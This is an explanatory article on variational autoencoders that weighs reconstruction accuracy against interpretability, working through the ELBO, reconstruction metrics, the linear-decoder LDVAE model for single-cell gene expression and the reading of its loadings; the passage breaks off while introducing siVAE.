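# Trading reconstruction accuracy for interpretability in variational autoencoders: linear decoders and beta-VAE

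## What is a variational autoencoder, and why are its latent dimensions hard to read?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network model that compresses each data point into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the data point from that list. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced it as a way to fit probability models with hidden variables to large datasets. Researchers have since applied it to images, speech, music and gene expression. Autoencoders are now often components of larger systems, according to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026).

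Each number in the compressed list is the value of one latent dimension. A biologist who compresses the activity of 20,000 genes into ten latent dimensions would want to know what each one represents, but the standard model does not guarantee that any of them represents something a person would recognise. Attempts to make the dimensions easier to interpret change either the decoder or the training objective, and they usually make reconstruction less accurate.

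### Encoder, prior and decoder

A simple dataset might contain greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one soft round blob on a dark background. The blob's size and brightness stay the same across images, and only its position changes. Each image contains 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to describe it, the blob's horizontal and vertical positions. These are the dataset's generative factors, meaning the properties of the world that vary across the data.

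An ordinary autoencoder has an encoder, which maps an image to latent values, and a decoder, which maps latent values back to an image. Training adjusts both until the output resembles the input. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that if both maps are linear, the result is principal component analysis (PCA), the classical method for summarising data along a few directions.

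In a VAE the encoder maps an image to a probability distribution over latent values instead of a single point. For each latent dimension j it outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ, and the model then draws a value

zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼ εⱼ,

where εⱼ is random noise from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If one dimension happens to record horizontal position, an image with the blob towards the right might get μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, which places the blob to within roughly a tenth of a unit. Writing the draw in this form keeps the randomness outside the network, so that training can work out how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. A single encoder serves every image. Older variational methods ran a separate optimisation for each data point, which Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe as the expense that the shared encoder avoids.

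The decoder takes the sampled values and outputs a distribution over images. For black-and-white pixels, it gives the probability that each pixel is on. For continuous brightness, the distribution is usually a Gaussian with a predicted mean for each pixel and some variance.

The last component is the prior, a fixed distribution over the latent space that does not depend on any image. It is usually a standard Gaussian, in which the latent dimensions are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. To generate a new blob image, we draw latent values from the prior and decode them. This works only if the encoder maps real images to the region the prior covers, so the training objective includes a penalty that encourages the encoder to do so.

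### The training objective

Ideally, training would maximise log p(x), the log-probability that the model assigns to a data point x. Computing it means adding up the contributions of every possible setting of the latent dimensions, which is intractable when the decoder is a neural network. Training therefore maximises a quantity that can never exceed log p(x), the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

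Here z is the vector of latent values, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over z given x, p(x|z) is the decoder's distribution over x given z, and p(z) is the prior. E is the average over z drawn from q(z|x). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

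The bound takes only a few lines to derive. By the definition of conditional probability, p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z|x), where p(z|x) is the true distribution of the latent values behind x. Multiply and divide by q(z|x), take logarithms and average over q(z|x). The result is

log p(x) = E[log p(x, z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

The divergence on the right cannot be negative, so the expectation before it is a lower bound on log p(x). Replacing p(x, z) with p(x|z) p(z) turns that expectation into the ELBO above. The gap between the ELBO and log p(x) is the divergence, which measures the encoder's error in approximating p(z|x). A higher ELBO can mean a better model of the data, a more accurate encoder, or both.

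When the encoder's distribution is a Gaussian with a separate variance for each dimension and the prior is standard Gaussian, the KL term has a closed form, which Kingma and Welling derived in their original paper:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²),

with the sum running over the latent dimensions. Its average over the dataset is also known as the rate, because it bounds how much information the code carries about the data. Suppose one dimension records horizontal position with σ = 0.1 for every image, while the means have average 0 and variance 0.99 across the dataset. The formula then averages to log 10, or 2.3 nats. Locating the blob ten times more precisely would cost another 2.3. A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image costs nothing and carries nothing, and *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) accordingly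 counts a dimension as informative only if its average KL exceeds a set threshold.

*A Tutorial on VAEs* (Yu, 2020) explains that the two terms of the objective push the encoder in opposite directions. Accurate reconstruction favours small σ and widely spaced μ, so that the decoder can distinguish images, while the KL term favours σ near 1 and μ near 0. Neither term includes the generative factors, so an encoder may use one dimension for horizontal position and one for vertical, or it may mix the two coordinates across several dimensions. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) found that an ordinary VAE trained on this kind of blob dataset spread the two coordinates over four latent dimensions.

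### Three ways to report reconstruction

Whether an interpretable model loses accuracy depends on how its makers measured accuracy. Three measures are common, and their values are not comparable.

Squared error is the sum over pixels of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where xᵢ is the true brightness of pixel i and x̂ᵢ is the decoder's prediction. Dividing by the number of pixels D gives the mean squared error. Both depend on the scale of the data, so measuring brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes them 65,025 times as large.

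Negative log-likelihood, −log p(x|z), is the penalty that the decoder's whole distribution incurs on the true image. For a Gaussian decoder with the same variance τ² at every pixel, it equals

(squared error) / 2τ² + (D/2) log(2πτ²).

With τ² fixed at 1, the negative log-likelihood is half the squared error plus a constant. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) show in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that training on squared error amounts to assuming a variance of 1. A different variance gives a different negative log-likelihood for the same reconstruction. For example, if the decoder rebuilds a blob image with a mean squared error of 0.01, the negative log-likelihood is about 3,784 nats when τ² = 1 and about −3,619 nats when τ² = 0.01.

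Negative values can arise because a continuous distribution can have a density above 1. Pixels in digital images take only a limited set of values, so a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by placing ever narrower spikes on those values, as *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) warned. Adding uniform noise to the pixels before fitting the model prevents this, and *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes this step as standard practice.

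The ELBO is the expected log-likelihood minus the KL term, so it does not measure reconstruction alone. For example, a model with an expected negative log-likelihood of 100 nats and a KL term of 20 nats has an ELBO of −120 nats. A model with values of 115 and 5 has the same ELBO but reconstructs worse.

Rybkin and colleagues' tests on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, show how widely ELBO values can differ between decoders. They reported the negative of the ELBO, which is an upper bound on −log p(x). It was between roughly 9,000 and 10,800 for decoders with discrete outputs, 2,184 for a Gaussian decoder with variance 1, and about −3,300 for a Gaussian decoder with a single learned variance. Most of that spread comes from the choice of distribution and has little to do with the pictures. Learning a separate variance for every pixel improved the bound further, to −3,592, but the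 images sampled from that model were far worse by a standard measure of visual quality.

According to the same paper, many implementations average the squared error over pixels, although the ELBO uses a sum. For the 4,096-pixel blob images, averaging over pixels while summing the KL term has the same effect as multiplying the KL term by 4,096. Reconstruction can therefore be compared reliably between two models only if both use the same measure, output distribution and data scaling.

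### Why a nonlinear decoder is hard to read

Even if training makes latent dimension 1 exactly the blob's horizontal position and dimension 2 its vertical position, no single number describes how dimension 1 affects a given pixel, because the effect depends on the current values of both dimensions. For example, if the blob's brightness falls off as a Gaussian with a peak of 1 and a standard deviation of three pixels, and its centre is three pixels to the left of the chosen pixel, moving the blob one pixel to the right brightens that pixel by 0.19. If the centre is two pixels to the right of the chosen pixel, the same move darkens it by 0.19. If dimension 2 places the blob nine pixels higher, the move changes the pixel by only 0.002 in either case.

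The Jacobian is the table of slopes ∂x̂ᵢ/∂zⱼ, which give the change in each output i for a small change in each latent dimension j. A linear decoder has the form x̂ = Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Its Jacobian is W at every point, so one table describes the whole model. The Jacobian of a nonlinear decoder varies across the latent space. It is still commonly used to study image generators, including recent ones, but *Geometric Decoupling* (2026) describes it as an approximation of only the local geometry.

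Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, measured one consequence by training VAEs on images of handwritten digits and grouping the latent codes with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, clustering by straight-line distance in the latent space recovered the true groups with a score of 78%. Using distance along the surface that the decoder traces out in image space raised the score to 94%, and for 5, 6 and 9 it raised the score from 65% to 81%. Equal steps in the latent space evidently do not change the image equally. Some of the gain may instead come from the decoder's variance, because their distance also counts changes in that variance, which they designed to grow away from the data.

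*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017), however, found surprisingly little curvature in VAEs trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, so that straight lines in the latent space came close to the shortest paths between images. But low curvature in this sense does not make a decoder readable. The blob images have no such curvature away from the edges of the picture, because moving the blob one pixel changes the image by the same total amount wherever the blob is. Yet which pixels change, and whether they brighten or darken, still depends on the blob's position.

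People usually inspect a nonlinear decoder by latent traversal, which means changing one latent dimension in steps, holding the rest fixed, and looking at the decoded images. With two latent dimensions, a grid of images can cover the whole space, and Kingma and Welling printed such grids for digits and faces. With ten dimensions and ten steps along each, the grid would need ten billion images. Published traversals show only a few lines through the space, and the images may change differently along other lines. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* examined an ordinary VAE in which small steps mostly shifted the blob in the image by small, consistent amounts, but in some places a small step made it jump.

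### Two meanings of "interpretable"

Interpretability covers two different properties of a latent dimension. For gene expression, *Interpretable generative deep learning* (Treppner, Binder and Hess, 2022) distinguishes a dimension's link to the measured genes from its link to an outside characteristic, such as a disease. More generally, a latent dimension is *readable* if we can tell directly from the model how it affects the output, and *meaningful* if it corresponds to one feature that a person would name.

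The blob model with perfect position dimensions is meaningful, but its meaning can't be read from a table of weights. The reverse can happen with a linear decoder, which can draw the blob only by adding fixed patterns of light and dark in varying amounts. For a blob that may appear anywhere, PCA finds patterns shaped roughly like waves. We can inspect every weight in these patterns, but none of them represents horizontal position. Readable weights also don't determine which dimensions to look at, because rotating the latent space leaves the standard Gaussian prior unchanged.

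To make the latent dimensions readable, LDVAE, a model for single-cell gene expression, keeps a nonlinear encoder but uses a linear decoder, which is a single matrix. Biologists can use the matrix's weights much as they use the loadings in PCA, as Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe. To make the dimensions meaningful, beta-VAE keeps the nonlinear decoder and multiplies the KL term by a factor β greater than 1, in the hope that each dimension will represent a single generative factor. Treppner and colleagues caution that models built to be interpretable often predict less accurately or assign the data a lower likelihood.

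## How does a linear decoder make latent dimensions readable?

LDVAE's linear decoder is readable for the same reason that PCA is. Both predict each data point as Wz + b, and in PCA b is the average data point. W has one row per variable and one column per latent dimension. Its entry wᵢⱼ, the loading of variable i on latent dimension j, is the change in the prediction for variable i when latent value j rises by one unit. If a gene has a loading of 0.5 on a latent dimension, two cells that differ by 2 on that dimension and agree on all the others differ by 1 in the gene's predicted expression.

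Each column of W shows which genes rise and fall together. *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders* (Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues, 2020) relates these columns to gene programs, which are sets of genes that cells tend to express together. Factor analysis turns the same equation into a probability model by giving z a standard Gaussian prior and adding noise with a separate variance for each variable. It therefore has the form of a VAE with a linear decoder but no encoder network.

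PCA also uses W to compute latent values from data, so a PCA loading shows both how much a gene contributes to a cell's latent value and how the latent value affects the gene's predicted expression. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (Pottier, Lesueur and Thorin, 2026) separates these two kinds of readability. A linear encoder shows which inputs make up a latent dimension, and a linear decoder shows which output pattern the dimension produces. The paper's example of a readable decoder uses images that record many wavelengths at each pixel. Researchers set the decoder's columns to the known spectra of pure materials, and the latent values then estimate how much of each material a pixel contains. LDVAE instead learns its columns from the data.

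### Why keep a neural encoder?

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules it detects from each gene in each cell. Most counts are zero (89% and 98% of the entries in the two mouse-embryo datasets that Svensson and colleagues analysed). PCA suits such data badly because it amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution, which allows negative and fractional values. Linear factor models with count distributions, such as ZINB-WaVE, existed before LDVAE. Biologists can read ZINB-WaVE's gene weights much as they read PCA's.

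The obstacle was computing time. With Gaussian noise, a single matrix formula gives the best latent values for a cell. Count distributions generally have no such formula, so a conventional method has to search for the latent values of each cell, in datasets that by 2020 contained hundreds of thousands of cells. A VAE avoids this search by using one encoder for all cells, and it can be trained on small random subsets of them. Once the latent values are known, the decoder's prediction does not depend on the encoder, so the encoder can be as nonlinear as necessary without making the loadings harder to read.

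### From latent values to counts

LDVAE modifies scVI (single-cell variational inference), a VAE for gene counts. The scVI model describes how the counts in one cell could arise:

1. Draw the latent values z from a standard Gaussian.
2. Draw the cell's depth s from a log-normal distribution. Depth is roughly the total number of RNA molecules that the experiment recovers from the cell, and it varies for technical reasons.
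3. Pass z through a neural network f and apply the softmax function, which turns the network's outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. The share ρᵢ is the expected fraction of the cell's RNA that comes from gene i.
4. For each gene, draw a rate λᵢ from a gamma distribution with mean ρᵢ and shape θᵢ.
5. Draw the count yᵢ from a Poisson distribution with mean sλᵢ.

The model includes the gamma step because real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Treppner and colleagues attribute the extra variation to mixed cell populations and to processes such as the cell cycle. Combining the last two steps gives a negative binomial distribution with mean m = sρᵢ and variance m + m²/θᵢ. For example, a gene with a share of 0.002 in a cell of depth 5,000 has an expected count of 10. The variance of that count would be 10 under a Poisson distribution and 60 under a negative binomial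 with θᵢ = 2.

LDVAE replaces the network f in step 3 with a matrix W and leaves the other steps as they are. The encoder is still a neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units by default.

### The softmax stays after the linear map

Svensson and colleagues write the new step as a plain matrix product, without the softmax. Taken literally, that equation could produce a negative expression level, which cannot be the mean of a gamma distribution. The original implementation of LDVAE, in the scvi-tools software library, does include the softmax. In *Source code for scvi.models.modules*, the decoder applies the matrix, then a rescaling step called batch normalisation, then the softmax, and finally multiplies the shares by the cell's depth. Zhao, Lalchand and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Amortized GPLVMs for Single Cell Transcriptomics Data*, also include the softmax in their description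 of LDVAE and note that it makes the mapping only partly linear. The library's tutorial, *Linearly decoded VAE*, leaves out the softmax and describes a gene's expression as proportional to a weighted sum of the latent values.

The difference matters for reading the loadings. Each gene first receives a score

aᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ,

where bᵢ is a baseline for the gene. The softmax then gives it the share

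ρᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ),

with the sum running over all genes. Suppose there are only three genes, with equal baselines and loadings of 1, 0 and −1 on a single latent dimension.

| Loading | Share at z = 0 | Share at z = 1 | Share at z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

The first gene gains 0.332 in the first step and only 0.202 in the second, so its loading does not describe a fixed change in its share. The second gene has a loading of zero, yet it loses about a quarter of its share in the first step. What stays constant is the ratio between genes. Each step multiplies the ratio of the first gene to the second by e, about 2.72, because

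log(ρᵢ/ρₖ) = (bᵢ − bₖ) + Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ − wₖⱼ) zⱼ.

A single table of weights thus describes the whole model, as with any linear decoder, but its entries describe log-ratios between genes.

The effect on one gene's own share follows from differentiating the softmax:

∂ log ρᵢ / ∂zⱼ = wᵢⱼ − Σₖ ρₖ wₖⱼ.

The last term is the average loading on the dimension, weighted by each gene's current share. A gene gains share only if its loading is above this average. With thousands of genes, the average may be close to zero, and the loadings then behave almost as the tutorial describes. Highly expressed genes can move the average away from zero. For example, if a group of genes makes up 30% of a cell's RNA and has a loading of 2, while all other genes have a loading of 0, one step along the dimension raises the group's share to 76%. Every other gene falls to about a third of its previous share.

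Adding the same number to every loading in a column doesn't change the shares. Loadings of 3, 2 and 1 would give the same table as above, and the third gene's share would still fall from 0.333 to 0.090 despite its positive loading. Therefore, the order of the genes within a column is safer to interpret than the sign or absolute size of a single loading. Subtracting the column's average from each loading makes absolute sizes easier to compare.

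### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales each gene's raw score, Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ, before the softmax. It subtracts the score's mean across cells, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γᵢ and adds a learned shift. ("Batch" here means the small group of cells in one training step; biologists also use the word for cells processed together in the laboratory.) Because of the rescaling, the raw weights are not the loadings that act on the shares. The corrected loading is

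γᵢ wᵢⱼ / √(vᵢ + δ),

where vᵢ is the running estimate of the score's variance and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Novella-Rausell, Peters and Mahfouz (2026), in *Integrative Learning of Disentangled Representations from Single-Cell RNA-Sequencing Datasets*, give the same correction in matrix form.

Correcting the weights for batch normalisation can change the ranking of genes considerably. If two genes both have a raw weight of 0.5 and γᵢ = 1, but their scores have variances of 0.25 and 4, their corrected loadings are about 1 and 0.25. The means and variances are fixed after training, so the corrected loadings describe the decoder exactly, up to the softmax. Zhao and colleagues object that batch normalisation makes the decoder harder to interpret, which is true only of the raw weights.

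Batch normalisation also supplies the baselines bᵢ, because the linear layer in scvi-tools' *scvi.module.LDVAE* has no constant term by default. Without batch normalisation, and with data from a single laboratory batch, the model would predict the same share for every gene in a cell whose latent values are all zero, which no real cell resembles. This may partly explain why Svensson and colleagues got better results with batch normalisation.

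### Latent values that are positive and sum to one

Svensson and colleagues also tried a logistic-normal distribution for the latent values. The encoder draws from a Gaussian and then applies a softmax to the sampled latent values, so they are positive and sum to 1. A cell with values 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is a mixture of three extreme profiles, which Svensson and colleagues interpret as archetypal cell types. When one latent value is 1 and the rest are 0, the corresponding column of loadings and the gene baselines determine the whole expression profile.

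Positive latent values also remove an ambiguity. With Gaussian latent values, a gene with a negative loading scores higher in cells on the negative side of the dimension, so one column can describe a different program at each end. In the logistic-normal model, a negative loading can only lower the gene's score. Svensson and colleagues found that this model was more effective at grouping cells that use a particular program onto a single dimension.

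The constraint leads to a higher reconstruction error than Gaussian values do, and it has other drawbacks. One latent value cannot rise unless others fall, so an ordinary latent traversal is impossible. The other values always determine the last one, and the latent dimensions were more strongly correlated than in the Gaussian version.

### What LDVAE found in mouse embryos

The first dataset contained 125,775 cells from 411 mouse embryos at the stage when the main layers of the body form. Svensson and colleagues fitted an LDVAE with 20 latent dimensions and compared the result with existing cell-type labels from the biologists who produced the data. Dimensions 2 and 17 together separated three cell types: the epiblast, which gives rise to the body of the embryo; the extraembryonic endoderm, which contributes to supporting tissue such as the yolk sac; and the erythroid cells, which become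 red blood cells.

The loadings connected these dimensions to genes. Pou5f1 and Tdgf1, two genes important in epiblast development, varied together along dimension 2. The Hbb genes, which encode part of haemoglobin and are characteristic of erythroid cells, varied along dimension 17. However, the paper also describes dimension 17 as the axis between epiblast and extraembryonic endoderm, and associates the difference between epiblast and erythroid cells with dimension 2. Strong loadings identify genes that change along a dimension, but a biologist still has to check which cells lie at each end.

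The model did not use the cell-type labels, so the agreement with known biology is evidence that the model's columns can be meaningful. But 20 dimensions form 190 pairs, and Svensson and colleagues discuss this pair because it separated known cell types. We cannot tell from this example how many of the other dimensions are as easy to interpret.

Svensson and colleagues used the second dataset to test speed, fitting ten latent dimensions to 1,949,131 cells from 61 embryos. They believed the data came from the largest single-cell study published at the time. Running time grew in proportion to the number of cells. Ten passes through the data took 5 seconds per 1,000 cells on an ordinary processor and 2 seconds on a consumer graphics card. They reported a total of less than an hour for the full dataset on the card, although at the rounded rate of 2 seconds, ten passes would take about 65 minutes.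 Models trained on more than 100,000 cells converged after two or three passes, so ten would not normally be needed.

### Reading a fitted model

A biologist starts by extracting the loadings. According to scvi-tools' user guide, *LDVAE*, the full matrix has one column for each latent dimension and one for each category of any added variable, such as the laboratory batch. The function that returns the loadings corrects them for batch normalisation and drops the laboratory-batch columns (scvi-tools, *Source code for scvi.models.vae*).

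The next step is to sort the genes in each column by loading and look at both ends. The tutorial does this for 6,855 human blood cells, using the 1,000 most variable genes and ten latent dimensions, and prints the five highest and five lowest loadings. On dimension 5, RTKN2 and FOXP3 are at the top with 2.6 and 2.5, while LYZ, S100A9 and S100A8 are at the bottom with about −1.5. FOXP3 is a marker of regulatory T cells, and the S100A genes are markers of monocytes, another type of white blood cell. Since the loadings of FOXP3 and LYZ are 2.5 and −1.6, one step along the dimension multiplies the ratio of FOXP3 to LYZ by exp(4.1), or about 60.

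A gene program may be spread across more than one column. For example, CD8A and CD8B, which mark a type of T cell, appear at the positive end of dimension 0 and the negative end of dimension 8. The signs have no biological meaning, because flipping the sign of both a latent dimension and its loadings leaves the model unchanged.

The biologist then plots the cells' latent values to see which cells lie at each end of a dimension. Treppner and colleagues did this for 7,480 blood cells and 2,000 genes. The first two dimensions separated monocytes, B cells and natural killer cells. The loadings linked the first dimension to CD79A and CD79B, which mark B cells, and the second to NKG7 and GNLY, which mark natural killer cells.

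Unlike PCA's components, LDVAE's dimensions are not automatically ordered by how much variation they explain. Svensson and colleagues order them with an eigendecomposition of the latent values' covariance matrix, which finds directions of variation and the variance along each. These directions can combine several latent dimensions, so they rank the original dimensions cleanly only when those dimensions are nearly uncorrelated. A dimension with little variance can still have a large effect if its loadings are large, because when the dimensions are uncorrelated, dimension j contributes its variance times the squared loading wᵢⱼ² to the variance of gene i's score.

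No established threshold separates a meaningful loading from noise. Treppner and colleagues mention tests based on shuffling the data, but these tests are too slow for large numbers of genes. They also cite evidence that scVI often identifies genes as varying together when they do not, and warn that LDVAE may do the same. A list of top genes is therefore a hypothesis to check against other data.

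Without a linear decoder, researchers have to infer a gene's role by testing how the network behaves. *Deep learning-aided inter-species-comparison reveals shared and distinct molecular patterns in cynomolgus monkey* compares activated T cells from monkeys and humans and includes such a test for scGen, a VAE with a nonlinear decoder. The test shifts the input for one gene at a time and measures how far the cell moves in the latent space. Unlike a loading, which describes the decoder's effect on a gene, the result describes the encoder's sensitivity to it.

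### Separate loadings for shared and private variation

An LDVAE fitted to treated and untreated cells puts all the variation into one set of latent dimensions. The effect of the treatment may then end up in the same dimensions as the differences between cell types. Novella-Rausell and colleagues built spVIPES, a model that gives two datasets a set of shared dimensions and each dataset its own private dimensions.

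Each dataset has its own encoder. The model computes the shared dimensions by combining the two encoders' estimates for cells of the same type with the prior, which acts as a third estimate with mean 0 and variance 1. Estimates with lower variance get more weight. For example, if the encoders give means of 1.0 and 0.6, each with variance 0.5, the combined mean is 0.64. The standard version needs cell-type labels to match the cells. Another version matches them by optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance is as small as possible.

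Each dataset has two linear decoders, one for the shared dimensions and one for the private dimensions, each with its own softmax. For each gene in each cell, a small nonlinear network sets the probability of using one decoder's prediction or the other's. The loadings are therefore conditional, as Novella-Rausell and colleagues acknowledge. A private loading, for example, describes a gene only when the model uses the private decoder for it. Changing a latent value can also change which decoder the model uses, and the loadings don't capture that effect.

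The separation worked well on simulated data. A linear classifier identified the cell type with an accuracy of 1.00 from the shared dimensions and 0.24 from the private dimensions. For gene programs that the simulation made specific to one dataset, the accuracy was 0.26 from the shared dimensions and 0.82 from the private ones.

A test on human blood cells used interferon-β, a signalling protein that activates known genes. As expected, four of these genes, ISG15, ISG20, IFIT3 and IFI6, had consistently larger absolute loadings on the private dimensions of the treated cells than on the shared dimensions. However, absolute loadings from two softmax decoders are not strictly comparable, because adding a constant to a column of loadings doesn't change the predictions.

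Results from injured mouse kidneys were less clear. Five genes linked to failed repair had larger typical loadings after long injuries than after short ones on private dimensions 0, 2 and 4, but smaller loadings on the other private dimensions. Each group has its own private dimensions, so there is no particular reason to compare dimension 0 in one group with dimension 0 in the other.

Separate decoders also allow the two datasets to contain different genes. Only 5,677 genes in the zebrafish and frog data have a one-to-one counterpart in the other species, and methods that need matching genes have to discard the rest. With spVIPES, more than half of the genes with the largest shared loadings had no such counterpart. SATURN, a method built for comparing species, still scored better overall at grouping cell types and mixing the two species.

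Novella-Rausell and colleagues caution that the training objective does not prevent information from leaking between the shared and private dimensions. Different random starting values can change which decoder accounts for a given signal, so a gene that appears in a private column after one training run may appear in a shared column after another.

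## How much accuracy does a linear decoder give up?

When the measure is squared error, a linear decoder can never reconstruct a dataset better than PCA with the same number of latent dimensions, however powerful the encoder. To see why, fix the decoder x̂ = Wz + b and look for the latent values that minimise ‖x − b − Wz‖² for one data point. Setting the derivative to zero gives

z = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ(x − b),

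provided that no column of W is a combination of the others. This is ordinary least squares. Geometrically, it picks the point closest to x on the flat surface that the decoder can reach. The formula multiplies x − b by a fixed matrix, so the best possible encoder for this decoder is itself linear. A neural encoder can learn to match it but cannot beat it.

The remaining choice is W. In PCA, the columns of W point along the directions of greatest variance in the data, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note minimises the total squared error. The remaining error is the variance in the directions left out. If a dataset has variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1 along its four principal directions, a linear decoder with two latent dimensions leaves at least 2 of the 10 units of variance unexplained. *OCCAM* (2026) uses a linear autoencoder with 256 latent dimensions as a baseline on 1.4 million gene expression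 profiles, and accordingly describes the subspace the autoencoder learns as closely related to PCA's.

A VAE with a linear decoder does somewhat worse than this limit. Sampling z adds Σⱼ σⱼ²‖wⱼ‖² to the expected squared error, where wⱼ is column j of W, and the KL term penalizes very small σⱼ.

### Where a nonlinear encoder helps

The argument assumes squared error and unconstrained latent values. Count data require a different error measure. Suppose a model has one gene and one latent dimension, z, and the count follows a Poisson distribution with mean exp(z). The likelihood is highest when exp(z) equals the count, so the best latent values for counts of 1, 10 and 100 are 0, 2.3 and 4.6. These three points don't lie on a straight line, so a linear encoder would get at least one of them wrong. LDVAE uses a softmax instead of a plain exponential, but its best latent values are a nonlinear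 function of the counts for the same reason.

For given decoder weights W, a neural encoder can't do better than a direct search for each cell's best latent values. The lowest negative log-likelihood that the search could reach is the limit for LDVAE's encoder, much as the least-squares solution is the limit for squared error. GLM-PCA, a factor model for counts, searches this way without an encoder, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describe LDVAE as similar to GLM-PCA with an encoder added. In practice, GLM-PCA is hard to optimise, which has limited its use.

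PCA can only reconstruct expression levels on a flat surface. LDVAE's predicted expression levels lie on a curved surface because of the softmax, although the log-ratios between genes lie on a flat one. LDVAE could therefore have a lower squared error than PCA on some datasets.

A nonlinear encoder also helps when the latent values must be positive or sparse. With a single column w and the requirement that z ≥ 0, the best latent value under squared error is

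z = max(0, wᵀ(x − b) / wᵀw).

This function has a bend at zero, which a linear encoder cannot reproduce. A penalty that favours sparse latent values creates a similar bend by setting small values to exactly zero. Such restrictions can raise the squared error for a given W but never lower it, and the nonlinear encoder keeps the increase as small as possible. Biologists may accept the increase to get a model they can interpret. In non-negative matrix factorisation, for instance, the latent values and loadings are zero or positive, so the model represents each cell as a weighted sum of gene programs.

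### A circle in one latent dimension

The accuracy a linear decoder gives up is easiest to calculate for data on a curve. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Their total variance is 1, half of it horizontal and half vertical. With one latent dimension, a linear decoder can only output points on a line, and by symmetry every line through the centre is equally good. If the line is horizontal, the best reconstruction of (cos θ, sin θ) is (cos θ, 0). The squared error is sin² θ, which averages ½ around the circle, so at least half of the variance remains unexplained whichever encoder is used.

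A nonlinear decoder can treat the latent value as an angle and output (cos z, sin z). If the encoder supplies the exact angle, the error is zero. In a VAE, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians would raise the average squared error to about 0.01. The two ends of the range of angles meet on the circle, so a continuous encoder has to sweep from one end of the range to the other over some part of the circle. If that part is 1% of the circle, the decoder places its points almost at random, which adds about 0.02. The total error is about 3% of the variance, compared with 50% for the line.

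With two latent dimensions, the linear decoder reproduces the circle exactly. A linear decoder can make up for its flatness with extra dimensions, but it may need many. *Bayesian Inverse Problems with Conditional Sinkhorn Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) gives an example from a set of curves that vary over time. A nonlinear autoencoder, trained to leave unnecessary latent dimensions almost constant, used only 7 of its 50. With 7 dimensions, PCA had about 20 times the autoencoder's reconstruction error (measured by Euclidean distance), and it needed at least 30 to come close.

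Gene expression can also follow a loop, because dividing cells pass through a repeating cycle of phases. Zhao, Lalchand and colleagues built a model in which one latent dimension has a periodic effect on gene expression and fitted it to 22,188 human skin cells. The positions it inferred along the cycle roughly matched the phases other researchers had assigned. A linear decoder would need two latent dimensions to represent this loop, and neither would be the phase by itself.

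### LDVAE against an unrestricted decoder

Svensson and colleagues compared LDVAE with the ordinary scVI model on their first mouse-embryo dataset. They trained scVI and four versions of LDVAE for 100 passes through the data. The four versions used either Gaussian or logistic-normal latent values, each with and without batch normalisation. They measured reconstruction error, which in scVI is the negative log-likelihood of the counts.

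The unrestricted model had the lowest error, and on held-out cells the LDVAE version with Gaussian latent values and batch normalisation came closest. Batch normalisation made no clear difference to the logistic-normal version on this dataset, but it helped on the larger one.

The paper's abstract describes LDVAE as interpretable "without sacrificing much accuracy". A plot shows which model reconstructs better, but the text gives no error values and doesn't define how much lost accuracy would be too much. The notebooks and data behind the analysis are public, as *Data and analysis files for linear scVI paper* (2019), so others can repeat the comparison.

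Even with exact values, a percentage difference in negative log-likelihood would be easy to misread. Counts are noisy, so even a perfect model has a large negative log-likelihood. For a gene whose count follows a Poisson distribution with mean 10, it averages about 2.6 nats per cell even if the model predicts the mean exactly. It is more informative to compare both models with a baseline that predicts the same average profile for every cell. For example, if the baseline scored 1,000 nats per cell, scVI 900 and LDVAE 910, LDVAE's negative log-likelihood would be only 1.1% higher than scVI's, but its improvement over the baseline would be 10% smaller.

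Svensson and colleagues also found that LDVAE's latent dimensions were less correlated with each other than those of the unrestricted model. A nonlinear decoder can produce very different expression profiles along a straight line in the latent space, so separate directions are less necessary.

### siVAE

A model can also combine a nonlinear decoder with approximate loadings. Choi, Li and Quon (2023) proposed such a model, siVAE, for single-cell data. They argued that LDVAE and similar models lose accuracy because they are in effect linear methods.

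siVAE has two encoders. One takes a cell's expression across all genes and outputs a distribution over that cell's latent values z, as in an ordinary VAE. The other takes a gene's expression across all training cells and outputs a distribution over a second vector v of the same length, which belongs to the gene. Two decoder networks, g for cells and h for genes, transform these vectors further. The predicted expression of gene i in cell c is the dot product

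x̂ = h(vᵢ) · g(z_c).

In an ordinary VAE, the last layer of the decoder has a fixed list of weights for each gene. siVAE computes this list from vᵢ instead.

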